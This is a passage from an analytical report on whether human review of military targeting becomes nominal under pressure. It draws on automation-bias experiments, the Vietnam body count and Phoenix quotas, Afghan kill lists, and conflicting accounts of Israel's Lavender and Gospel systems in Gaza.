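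In the nine-country study, people who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for those who knew a little more and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. Harder rounds, which gave people less time and hid more of the aircraft, raised the chance of switching by about 3.5 percentage points. Because the advice was often right, switching does not necessarily indicate automation bias.

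Kahn and colleagues compared West Point cadets with the public on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). These totals appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When they looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

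The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4 per cent of trials against 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but they counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, and the number of trials is close to the total for all easier rounds with AI advice. The rejections may therefore include many people whose first answer was already correct and who rightly kept it.

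Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how the survey described the adviser. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was described as "extensively tested" and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public's rate hardly differed. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of good calibration, which it would be if such descriptions were reliable, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An officer who hears that a targeting system has passed extensive tests may likewise trust it more, whatever the tests involved.

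West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, but other differences between the groups may also explain it. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, but they cannot account for every other difference between volunteers at a military academy in 2025 and members of the public in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

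Neither survey tested review at high volume. Participants made ten decisions in the main task, so they had no queue and little time to grow tired. Half the types of advice were wrong, so participants could not get used to a tool that is nearly always right, as the Patriot crews had. The cadets were also students, not targeting officers whose commander was waiting for more strikes.

Real consequences, which the surveys lacked, might make people more careful, but they could also make people rely more on the AI. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer to the AI more often when it was wrong.

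## Did pressure to produce targets weaken review before machine learning?

American officers in Vietnam and Afghanistan worked under pressure to produce more targets. Their records and recollections suggest that review can become a formality even when people propose the targets rather than software, as they did in both wars. The evidence is strongest for one offensive in Vietnam, where several officers described the same pressure. It is weaker for the Phoenix programme and the Afghan kill list, because the surviving figures mostly record results and rarely record mistakes.

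### The body count in the Mekong Delta

The Vietnam War had few front lines, so US commanders judged progress largely by the body count, the number of enemy dead that their units reported. From December 1968 to May 1969, the Army's Ninth Infantry Division led Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a farming region of nearly six million people. According to Turse's *A My Lai a Month* (2008), the division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 Americans, but captured only 748 weapons. The Vietnam War Commemoration's official account, *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*, gives almost the same figures.

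The reported body count was about 15 dead for every weapon captured. Captured weapons are a useful check on a body count because units had to hand in any rifle they reported but could report a dead guerrilla without proof. Army officials replied that soldiers had trouble recovering weapons in swamps, at night and when the shooting was done from helicopters. The US command in Vietnam added that many of the dead were unarmed guerrillas, and said it could not substantiate the claim that a considerable proportion were civilians.

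The Army's explanation may be partly right, because civilian deaths alone may not account for the gap between bodies and weapons. An American official told Newsweek's reporters that as many as 5,000 of the dead were civilians, but that would still leave 5,900 dead, about eight for every captured weapon. The Army's explanation also undermines the body count, because soldiers who could not reach a body to pick up a rifle could not check who the dead person was either. Difficult terrain also does not easily explain why one of the division's ten infantry battalions captured 40 per cent of the weapons the division captured, a figure calculated by Major Edwin Deagle, that battalion's second in command.

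The division's maps marked populated areas, where artillery observers were supposed to hold their fire. In letters to the Army's leaders, which Turse found in the National Archives, a soldier who signed himself "Concerned Sergeant" described how this safeguard was overridden. When an observer refused to fire on a village, the battalion commander would swear at the company commander over the radio and falsely declare that the troops were in contact with the enemy. The observer then fired. He could recognise a bad target but lacked the authority to reject it, so his review was nominal.

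Officers who gave their names supported much of the anonymous letter, which would be weak evidence on its own. Deagle said that pressure on the artillery had worn away most of the safeguards on firing near villages, and that he had warned the division's commander, General Julian Ewell, that they would kill many civilians. Robert Gard, who commanded the division's artillery, said nobody had told him of any restriction on firing in or near villages. Ewell's chief of staff, Colonel Ira Hunt, disagreed, saying that the division did not fire artillery near villages and that he found it "unbelievable" that anyone would shoot civilians to raise a body count. In a 1974 book, Ewell and Hunt also denied that they had been obsessed with the count.

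Another officer, Major William Taylor, recalled flying over rice fields with Hunt when the door gunner suddenly opened fire. Hunt told him they had just killed two Viet Cong, and reported the deaths by radio. When Taylor later asked how he knew, Hunt answered that the two were wearing black pyjamas. Taylor said he thought farm workers wore those too. If Taylor remembered correctly, nobody outside the helicopter had a chance to question the identification before the deaths became part of the body count.

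Louis Janowski, an American adviser in the Delta, wrote in 1970 that if 8 per cent of an area's people were Viet Cong, about 8 per cent of those killed by helicopters and other supporting forces were too. This was his impression from flying on missions and evacuating wounded children and old people, not a measurement. If he was right, the crews' judgement was no better than chance at picking out Viet Cong.

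The Army's acting general counsel asked a Vietnam veteran to assess the sergeant's first letter. The veteran found it believable because an officer's career could depend on the body count, and units could earn rest and medals with it. He thought the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to "report every Vietnamese casualty as an enemy casualty", was close to irresistible. Both would raise the count, so no one could tell from the count alone which was happening. The Army dropped its inquiry into the letters in 1971 before investigators had interviewed the sergeant. Ukraine, which now awards its units points for hits, requires confirmation of each one.

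### Quotas in the Phoenix programme

The Phoenix programme was more like modern targeting because it kept lists of named people. From 1968 to 1972 it coordinated South Vietnam's police, militias and soldiers against the "Viet Cong infrastructure", the organisation that recruited, taxed and governed for the communist side. American advisers supported the programme. Officials recorded a "neutralization" whenever a member of the infrastructure defected, was detained or died.

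The Phoenix programme's goal in 1969 was 1,800 neutralizations a month. The CIA's *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix* (1973), a briefing for William Colby before his confirmation hearings, attributes the quotas to the South Vietnamese government, which wanted "a real push". The government set goals for each area based on the enemy's estimated strength and the ability of local forces, with separate goals for senior figures. Colby had overseen American support for the programme, so the agency had a reason to emphasise the Vietnamese role.

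The CIA had also defended the numbers while the programme was running. Its *Comments on the 6 October 1969 Paper Entitled "The Phoenix Program"* (1969) argues that goals based only on present capabilities would provide "little stimulus to progress". It concedes that the figures were mainly useful to people far away, since a programme manager in Saigon needed them to compare districts, but a district chief could tell how things were going without them.

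Names came from informers, police, soldiers, captured documents and prisoners, and staff at district centres kept a file on each suspect. *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass, 2015) reports that in 1971 a single defector, whom the security forces had never heard of, gave interrogators details on 52 other people. Officials paid some informers according to the value of their information. The Citizendium wiki article *Phoenix Program* says that quotas encouraged people to denounce others to settle grudges. That is plausible when officials reward both informers and high numbers, but it is hard to know how often it happened.

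The rules for arresting someone in government territory were fairly demanding on paper. The CIA says that an arrest order needed three supporting reports from different agencies and the signature of an official, usually the province chief. But an official could issue the warrant after the arrest. The three-report rule did not cover fighting in communist-held areas, where, according to the agency, most of the dead were killed in combat.

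Often there was no nomination to review. Douglass analysed South Vietnam's database of 73,712 suspects from July 1970 to December 1972. Clerks created 65 per cent of the records only after the person had died, defected or been taken into government custody. About a third of killings and captures came from operations aimed at that person. In the rest, soldiers or police came across the person during other work and identified them as a member of the Viet Cong infrastructure then or later. An agent or informer identified roughly four in ten of the dead.

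A late entry was not necessarily false. The defector who named 52 people was also new to the database, and he had confirmed his own identity. But researchers cannot tell from the records how many entries were wrong. The database had a field for whether three sources, or one irrefutable source, had confirmed a suspect, but clerks normally filled it in only for people still at large. When archivists or programmers later converted the data, the blanks became "No". An earlier study therefore concluded that suspects with stronger evidence against them were less likely to die or go to prison. Douglass showed that this finding came entirely from the conversion error.

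Changes in the definition visibly affected the totals. In February 1969 American and South Vietnamese officials began to apply stricter rules on who counted as a member of the infrastructure. The CIA's monthly figure, which had stayed at about the same high level for three months, fell from 2,393 in January to 1,230 in February. There may also have been fewer operations that month, so the rules may not explain the whole drop. By August the figure had risen to 1,839, just above the quota. The agency put the total for January through August at 12,156, or 84 per cent of the goal, although its own monthly figures add up to 13,333.

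Under a second change, starting in 1970, a captured suspect counted only after receiving a sentence or detention order of at least a year, while a suspect who was killed counted without any such requirement. The table gives the CIA's yearly totals, with the share killed added.

| Year | Defected | Captured | Killed | Total | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 2,229 | 11,288 | 2,259 | 15,776 | 14% |
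| 1969 | 4,832 | 8,515 | 6,187 | 19,534 | 32% |
| 1970 | 7,745 | 6,405 | 8,191 | 22,341 | 37% |
| 1971 | 5,621 | 5,012 | 7,057 | 17,690 | 40% |
| 1972 | 1,586 | 2,138 | 2,675 | 6,399 | 42% |

There is little good evidence that the new rule led forces to kill people they would otherwise have captured. The largest rise in the share killed came in 1969, before the rule changed. Douglass's database, which appears to include captives with short sentences or none, puts the share killed at 31 per cent for the later period, about the same as in 1969. The rule probably changed what officials reported more than what soldiers did. The CIA told Colby that the share killed was "quite low" and cited 1968, the year with the lowest share of the five.

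Douglass's figures support the agency's main defence, that Phoenix was not mostly an assassination programme. Captures made up 45 per cent of neutralizations in the database and defections another 24 per cent. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* (2009) also places the truth between the claims of the programme's admirers and those of its critics. But neither finding shows how many people were on the lists by mistake.

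The count was also a poor guide to the programme's effect on the enemy. It exceeded 15,000 neutralizations in 1968, but that December the CIA's *Assessment of the PHOENIX Program* (1968) found no significant reduction yet in the communists' ability to carry out essential activities. Part of the reason may be that the total included results Phoenix had not brought about, such as defections under a separate amnesty programme and deaths in ordinary battles.

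### The Afghan kill list

In Afghanistan, the US-led coalition kept a list of people to kill or capture, called the Joint Prioritized Effects List. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* reports that the list had 744 names in September 2010, according to a copy leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. Staff ranked each person from one, the most important, to four. Of the 44 people listed in Kunar province, only one was ranked one, and more than 80 per cent were ranked three. Many belonged to local groups with no role in international terrorism.

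The decision to list someone left open when and how to strike. In October 2012 US staff prepared a request to kill Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander in Kunar. The request bore the seal of Central Command, which ran American operations in the region. In it, the staff summarised the attacks they attributed to him and judged that bad publicity, political trouble and local anger were all "unlikely". Before a strike, they required phone or radio signals that matched him, continuous video of the target, a visual identification within the previous 24 hours and a low probability of other damage. The file also had two maps and a "confidence level" marked between nine and ten on a scale from one to ten.

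These were real conditions, stricter than any the helicopter crews in the Delta had faced. But they mostly concerned whether the staff had found Munib, and were less useful for judging whether he should have been on the list. The confidence marker came without reasons, so an approver who doubted the case against Munib would have had to go back to the informers and intercepts behind the summary.

A chart of Munib's supposed associates included Haji Matin, a timber trader. Early in the war, a business rival had falsely told the Americans that Matin was a militant. US forces bombed his home and killed several members of his family, and he then became a formidable insurgent leader. By 2012 he really was an enemy, so a reviewer who looked only at his recent conduct would have found nothing wrong with the label.

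Some of the material also suggests that adding people to the list was easy. According to a slide about one district, most of the dozen or more "active targets" were already on a targeting list or "easily could be", and eliminating them would provide "demonstrable measures of success". One special operations task force carried out more than 2,000 missions across Afghanistan in the year to September 2012, or more than five a day. Drone strikes rose by 72 per cent from 2011 to 2012, as the military concentrated on hunting individuals.

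### A phone and the wrong man

Phones were central to finding people on the list. The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* reports that most drone strikes were aimed at phones, because a SIM card revealed its user's location. This method works only if the listed person is the one holding the phone.

In September 2010 a US attack in Takhar province killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. In *The Takhar attack*, an investigation for the Afghanistan Analysts Network research group, Clark blamed intelligence failures. American analysts had concluded from phone data that Amanullah was an active insurgent living under another name. The NATO-led force maintained that it had killed the right man.

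People in Takhar who knew Amanullah could have provided an independent check. More surveillance of the same phone would not have done so, since a former commander may well call active commanders. Clark's subtitle refers to the "parallel worlds" of US intelligence and Afghanistan, and she warned that targeted killing is only as lawful as the intelligence behind it is accurate.

### "Enemy killed in action"

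Operation Haymaker was a US campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in north-eastern Afghanistan. According to slides that an anonymous intelligence source gave to The Intercept, its airstrikes killed 219 people from January 2012 to February 2013 and achieved at least 35 "jackpots", the military's word for killing or capturing the intended person. Even if all 35 were among the dead, about 84 per cent of those killed were other people.

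The slides give more detail for five months in 2012. In 27 airstrikes, US forces killed 155 people and hit 19 intended targets. In 27 ground raids, they captured 61 people, 13 of them intended targets, and killed two. One column in the table divides "jackpots", the intended targets hit or captured, by missions, which gives 70 per cent for airstrikes and 48 per cent for raids. Airstrikes were clearly better by that measure, although nearly nine in ten of the people they killed were not the target. The measure also doesn't reflect that the raids left almost everyone alive for questioning.

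The slides label all 155 people "enemy killed in action", or EKIA. The source, who had worked on such missions, said the military applied this label to men of fighting age unless evidence proved they were not enemies. He thought most of the unnamed dead were probably groups of men or teenage boys who had been near the target. Some may well have been fighters, so not all of them should be counted as civilians. But few people would have searched a remote valley for evidence that a dead man was not an enemy, so the label would also have hidden many mistakes.

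A summary of the drone strike on Munib listed one enemy killed in action before anyone had confirmed that the dead man was Munib. Days later, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib, and gave a date after the drone strike. Either the announcement was a false account of the drone strike, or the man killed in the strike was someone else. If he was someone else, whoever wrote the summary had counted an unidentified man as an enemy.

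US special operations command in Afghanistan declined to answer questions about Haymaker because the campaign was still classified. The task force's own figures for 2011 and 2012 show 14 incidents with civilian casualties in more than 2,000 missions. The source called this number "highly suspect" and said the people who produced it could classify most deaths as legitimate. He had read after-action reports, but he was a critic of the programme, and outsiders cannot check his claim.

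The military did assess some results, and errors could be measured when someone was assigned to look for them. In its own slides, the military described the damage to al-Qaeda's leadership in the region as "marginal" and reported that strikes killed about one al-Qaeda target a year. Larry Lewis, who studied classified US records on contract to the military, also found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft.

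### What each name cost

Nominating a person as a target took work. A Phoenix quota of 1,800 a month, spread over South Vietnam's 228 districts, came to about eight people per district. To meet it with names from the files, staff had to find informers, question prisoners and compare reports. Their punch-card IBM mainframe stored names but did not suggest any. Four intelligence agencies supported the Haymaker campaign, which carried out 27 airstrikes in its busiest five months.

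This work limited how many names could reach an approver. To double that number, a commander had to find more people to do the work or accept weaker evidence, whereas one with scoring software need only lower its threshold. Intelligence officers have described demands for more targets in Gaza as well, where Israel had such software. The work also gave people a chance to notice mistakes, because someone had to read the reports before writing the summary, though Haji Matin's case shows that they could still miss one.

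The limit applied only where an attack required a file. In the Mekong Delta, the Concerned Sergeant described a policy of shooting anyone who ran. Helicopters would hover over a man in a field until he was frightened enough to run, and then the crew would kill him. The policy marked a person as an enemy by one feature, running, and took seconds to apply. Speedy Express may therefore be a closer precedent than the Phoenix or Afghanistan lists for machine nominations that take little effort to produce, even though nobody in the Delta had a list.

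## What did reviewers check when Israel used Lavender and the Gospel?

Israel went to war in Gaza in October 2023 with software that could propose targets much faster than analysts could research them. Intelligence officers who used it say that when it flagged a low-ranking suspect in the first weeks of the war, they often checked only that he was a man. Other insiders describe reviews that lasted hours. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) say their rules require an analyst to examine every target independently. These accounts partly concern different weeks, units and ranks of target, so they conflict less than they seem to. They also suggest that review was cursory mainly because commanders decided it should be, although their trust in the software probably influenced that decision.

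### Why the IDF wanted more targets

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had long kept a target bank with the exact coordinates of people and sites belonging to Hamas in Gaza and Hezbollah in Lebanon. The Washington Post described how the bank worked in December 2024, drawing on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the bank.

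*Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that in earlier conflicts the Israeli air force hit every target it knew of within a few weeks. To avoid running out again, Israel created a targeting directorate in 2019, where hundreds of soldiers and analysts were to compile targets before the next war began.

Aviv Kohavi, the IDF's chief of staff until early 2023, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the new software generated 100 a day. That is 730 times as many. Kohavi had championed these tools, and his figure counts all the targets the software generated, whether or not they were correct. It may describe a peak. A commander from Unit 8200 said in a talk that the IDF used data science to hit 450 targets during an 11-day war in 2021, or about 41 a day.

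Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, had argued for such software in a book published under a pen name. He wrote that people were a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them, though he still wanted a person to decide whether to attack.

After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the shortage of targets returned almost at once. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, told the cabinet that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked why the number was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) takes this exchange from a later account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, so it is second-hand. But two people familiar with the operation told The Post that the target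 bank ran low and that the IDF used software to refill it. By 10 November, the IDF said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day.

### How the two systems worked

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes places to attack, such as tunnels, rocket launchers and buildings. The Post describes it as a system that combines estimates from many smaller algorithms. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former military leader said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vetted the Gospel's recommendations, and a senior officer put those that passed into the target bank.

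The IDF has said it aims for a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's. This is a strong check only if the analyst reaches a conclusion before seeing the software's. In a commentary, RUSI notes that the IDF has not explained what happens when the two disagree. RUSI also doubts that the Gospel could produce finished targets, and thinks it more likely that software found patterns in the data while people created the targets.

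The fullest description of how Lavender ranks people comes from Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its partner Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

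Lavender was trained on records of known members. A source who had worked with the training team said the records also included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. Software trained on those records would give higher scores to other civilians who used their phones in similar ways. The officers said Lavender wrongly flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

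At its peak, Lavender listed 37,000 people as potential targets, according to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. He said the number changed all the time because it depended on "where you set the bar". On days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept shouting for more targets. At times the IDF also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then flagged police officers and civil defence staff.

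Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted officers when they came home. One of Abraham's sources said he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. At 20 minutes per name, one analyst would have needed 400 hours to check them all. The source said that adding them seemed, in retrospect, a serious decision, and that senior officers did not make such decisions.

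### The accounts side by side

Before the war, officers who wanted to kill someone at home had to complete a long process the IDF calls "incrimination". They cross-checked evidence that the person was a senior militant, found out where he lived, and established when he was there. This was feasible for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October, according to Abraham's sources, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it did not know who most of them were.

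About two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a random sample of Lavender's output, the army approved its lists for general use. From then on, the officers said, the army in effect asked them to treat Lavender's selections as orders, and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had flagged someone. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," B. said. He used the time to confirm, for example by listening to a voice, that the person was male, since the militant groups had no women in their military wings. A separate check of the expected harm to civilians followed.

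This check could detect that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. B. said the latter accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. The review was therefore nominal for men whom Lavender flagged wrongly, and B. said he had "zero added value as a human".

The Post's sources describe reviews that took more work and varied more. Vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Lavender's predictions had needed support from two pieces of human-derived intelligence, but the requirement dropped to one at the start of the war. An intelligence officer said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction.

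The IDF rejects much of this. In its 2024 reply to the Guardian, which also published the six officers' claims, the IDF said the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants it could attack. Wood and colleagues report that Israel has also likened it to a glorified Excel sheet.

| | Abraham's six officers | The Washington Post's sources | IDF |
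|---|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | Software that scores people from 1 to 100 | Software that gives a percentage likelihood of membership | A database that cross-references intelligence |
| How long did review take? | About 20 seconds for a junior suspect | Three minutes to five hours | No figure |
| What did the reviewer have to confirm? | That the person was a man | One piece of human-derived intelligence, previously two; at times only that the person was a man; in some cases nothing | That the target met the definitions in law and IDF directives |
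| Could the reviewer see the evidence? | There was no requirement to look | Yes, by opening the underlying data | Analysts must examine targets independently |
| How could they know? | They used AI to generate targets | Most spoke from experience in or around the system | It holds the orders and records |

The Post found that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a piece of intelligence came from an algorithm or a person. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said, adding that he or she was not sure even the report's author knew the difference. A commander who wanted to examine the software's recommendations more closely could not have identified them from the reports.

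### What the 2026 testimony adds

The documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, revived the dispute in September 2026. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, write that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers for the film, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham had already published some of the testimony, so not all 24 are new witnesses, and they may include some of the six officers from 2024.

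A military official replied in i24NEWS's *‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). The official had not seen the whole film and relied on press coverage, viewers' accounts and the filmmakers' statements. According to the official, the IDF's targeting process has seven stages:

1. Analysts gather and compare intelligence.
2. A separate intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate a target.
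3. Operational staff choose the weapon and the timing.
4. Military lawyers review the plan.
5. A commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.
6. Staff check surveillance again just before the strike.
7. A separate unit assesses the result.

The official said that everyone in the film had worked in the first stage and could not see what happened later. Zlochin also doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe (*NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, 2026). If they are right, an analyst who spent 20 seconds on a name might not have known that a colleague spent an hour on it the next day.

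But most of the later stages concern the weapon, the law and the expected harm, so they would not correct a mistaken identity. The second stage matters most, and the official did not say how long it took or how often the verifying officer rejected a name. Some witnesses describe work beyond the first stage. One of Abraham's 2024 sources had served in a target operations room, another said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes, and an officer in the film said he gave clearance for strikes.

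Israeli officials have also been inconsistent about the software. The official told i24NEWS that the IDF does not use AI to produce lists of targets. Ten days earlier, security officials had told a reporter for the news site Ynet that the military does use algorithms to incriminate targets. They added that at least two people handle each target before a strike (Ben Kimon, 2026, *The Technology at the Centre of the NAZA Storm*, in Hebrew). After intelligence staff prepare a target, an intelligence officer approves it, followed by a commander in the operations branch. As in the drone experiments, the second approval adds little if both people rely on the same information.

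Outsiders cannot question most of these witnesses. The soldiers in the film stay anonymous because they fear retaliation. Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, said the army would consider legal action against those involved in the film, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*. The soldiers' anonymity prevents readers from checking where and when each one worked. The i24NEWS official, who was also anonymous, complained that the IDF could not respond to the incidents because the filmmakers had not given it the details.

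### Which claims fit together

Much of the gap between 20 seconds and five hours may come from the target's rank. One officer, who defended the use of Lavender, told Abraham that it was worth an analyst's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant. The Post's range also covers the Gospel's recommendations, and checking a tunnel may require quite different work from checking a name. B.'s figure covers only the check that a target was male. A source also told the Post that at certain times officers had to confirm only that the target was a man. Kahn and colleagues' doubt about reviews lasting seconds may therefore be right for targets in general but wrong for junior suspects.

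The week of the war also matters, but Abraham's sources disagree about the timing. An officer called E. said that mass strikes on junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. According to the other sources, the army did not approve Lavender's lists for general use until about two weeks into the war. One of them said that officers put everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking system when Israeli brigades entered Gaza, a few weeks after the war began. Either someone's memory is wrong or E. saw only what his own unit was doing. The sources agreed that the practice had ended by April 2024, and they attributed this partly to American pressure.

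Units also differed. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the IDF's main "target factory", but attributes the uncorroborated attacks to the Gaza division. A reservist the London Review of Books calls David said commanders turned his unit, which had only watched people in Gaza, into a targeting unit as soon as the war started. Reviewers new to the work could well have had lower standards than the targeting directorate's staff.

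Elliott, a war crimes researcher, suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) that the accounts differ because the IDF is describing how its tools and procedures should work, while the officers are describing how people actually used them. The IDF's reply fits this reading. In it, the IDF states what analysts "must" do under its directives but gives no figures for how often they did it.

Elliott also estimates that each target could get about 17 minutes of one lawyer's attention. The IDF announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott assumes that ten lawyers were on duty at any time. That number is a guess, based on an outside estimate of at most 50 lawyers in the command responsible for Gaza. A former military lawyer objected in a published reply that armies do not need a lawyer to read every file, especially in a large war. According to RUSI's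 commentary, however, Israeli military lawyers must sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds in a day.

The officers' most serious claim is that the army itself gave permission to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence. Elliott's distinction between rules and practice does not cover this claim, which goes beyond saying that people ignored the rules. A wartime order may have overridden the directives that the IDF quotes, or officers may have misunderstood what they had permission to do. The IDF told Abraham that an independent examination by an analyst was required "in any case", which is inconsistent with such an order.

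The accounts also contradict each other about what the software does. "Database" and "ranking system" could describe the same thing, since a database can hold a score for each person. But the IDF also told the Guardian that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", while three people told The Post that Lavender estimates this. In a public lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a similar tool, used in 2021, that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. This is the IDF's weakest denial, because its own officer had described such a system before the war and under no obvious pressure.

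Accounts also differ on how the army limited civilian deaths. Abraham's sources said that the army set a fixed number of civilians it could kill along with any junior militant, and did not weigh each case. The official who spoke to i24NEWS said a witness had probably misunderstood a rule that a more senior officer must approve a strike once expected harm to civilians reaches a certain level. That is possible, but an officer who can approve strikes below that level without asking anyone may treat it as permission to cause that much harm.

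### The case that reviewers deferred

The officers may have approved Lavender's nominations because they trusted it, or because their commanders had told them to accept its output, including its known errors. Better training and screen design might reduce deference that comes from trust, but they would do little for a reviewer ordered to check only one thing.

B.'s account supports the view that officers deferred to the machine. "At first, we did checks to ensure that the machine didn't get confused," he said. Once it seemed to be right most of the time, officers relied on it and checked only the person's sex. Research on automation bias would predict this, because people usually check a tool less when it has been reliable. B. also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly".

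The Post reports that an individual analyst could open the information behind a prediction, so at least some analysts could have looked further. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI systems can enable authoritarian practices, argues that Lavender's degree of automation gave operators the option to defer to it. On this view, the IDF did not need to order operators to defer, because approving the name was the easiest thing to do.

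RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes short reviews to a likely combination of automation bias, pressure for quantity and fatigue. At least the fatigue was probably real, since David worked seven days a week, from early morning until late at night, for the first few weeks.

### The case that they followed orders

The officers also describe decisions that trust in software does not explain. If their accounts are right, commanders made every junior member of Hamas a target and cut the number of supporting sources from two to one, which a reviewer could not have done. When B. attacked at a lower threshold on slow days, he accepted people whom Lavender itself had rated as less likely to be militants. He said the reason was pressure from above.

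Several witnesses also knew that the software made mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with simple overconfidence in it. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one said. This source described a protocol of going ahead without knowing whether the machine was right about a particular person, because it was right often enough overall. The officer who defended this approach called it a willingness to accept the margin of error and "to live with it". Because the policy sets how many mistakes to tolerate, someone who applies it may still judge the machine's accuracy realistically.

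The arithmetic also suggests that commanders could have allowed more than 20 seconds to check a junior suspect if they had wanted to. B. said he did dozens of these checks a day, and 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes. He had other duties, but the number of names alone does not explain why he stopped at 20 seconds. The target factory as a whole may also have had time for longer checks. If 100 of its 300 soldiers were on duty at any moment and half of those vetted targets, they would have had 72,000 minutes a day, or nearly three hours for each of the 430 targets that the IDF was striking daily. Nominations outnumbered strikes, so the true average was lower, perhaps much lower.

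David described similar pressure without mentioning the software. He said his commander needed to show success to keep the leadership's support, and that "they lowered their standards" to find targets. Some people were on his unit's lists because they had already been under surveillance when the unit changed its job. Like the artillery observers in the Mekong Delta, his colleagues seem to have produced weak targets because superiors wanted more of them.

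One officer in *NAZA* said he knew of hundreds of cases in which a family was going about ordinary life, with a television on or a baby crying, before he cleared the strike. He explained that "the objective is to destroy". His testimony concerns the harm to civilians and doesn't address whether the target was a militant. He could hear who was in the house, so he was not relying on a machine for lack of other information.

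Several critics of the war also blame commanders more than software. Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing and that AI supplied the means. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch says that how the army uses these systems depends on "human decisions". In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who published an analysis of Lavender in 2026, say that the harm comes from the system's design. If they are right, the crucial choices came before anyone reviewed a target.

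### What would settle it

For junior suspects in the first weeks, orders explain more of the evidence than deference to the AI does. The witnesses have a motive to cite orders, since having followed a protocol is easier to live with than not having bothered to check. But some also admit things that this excuse doesn't require, such as adding 1,200 names without being asked, and The Post's sources independently describe a relaxed rule.

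The two explanations also overlap. B. said the check of a target's sex became the protocol after officers found that Lavender was usually right. If so, the commanders who wrote the protocol may themselves have trusted the software too much, and everyone below them then followed it. Their automation bias would have affected every name on the list. Studies that test only individual reviewers would not detect this.

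Orders and deference would leave different traces in the IDF's records and in further testimony:

| Evidence | If reviewers mainly deferred | If they mainly obeyed orders |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reviews before and after the army approved Lavender's lists | Reviews grew shorter in the days before the approval | Reviews grew shorter immediately after it |
| Nominations from software and from analysts, under the same rules | Reviewers spent less time on the software's | Reviewers spent about the same time on both |
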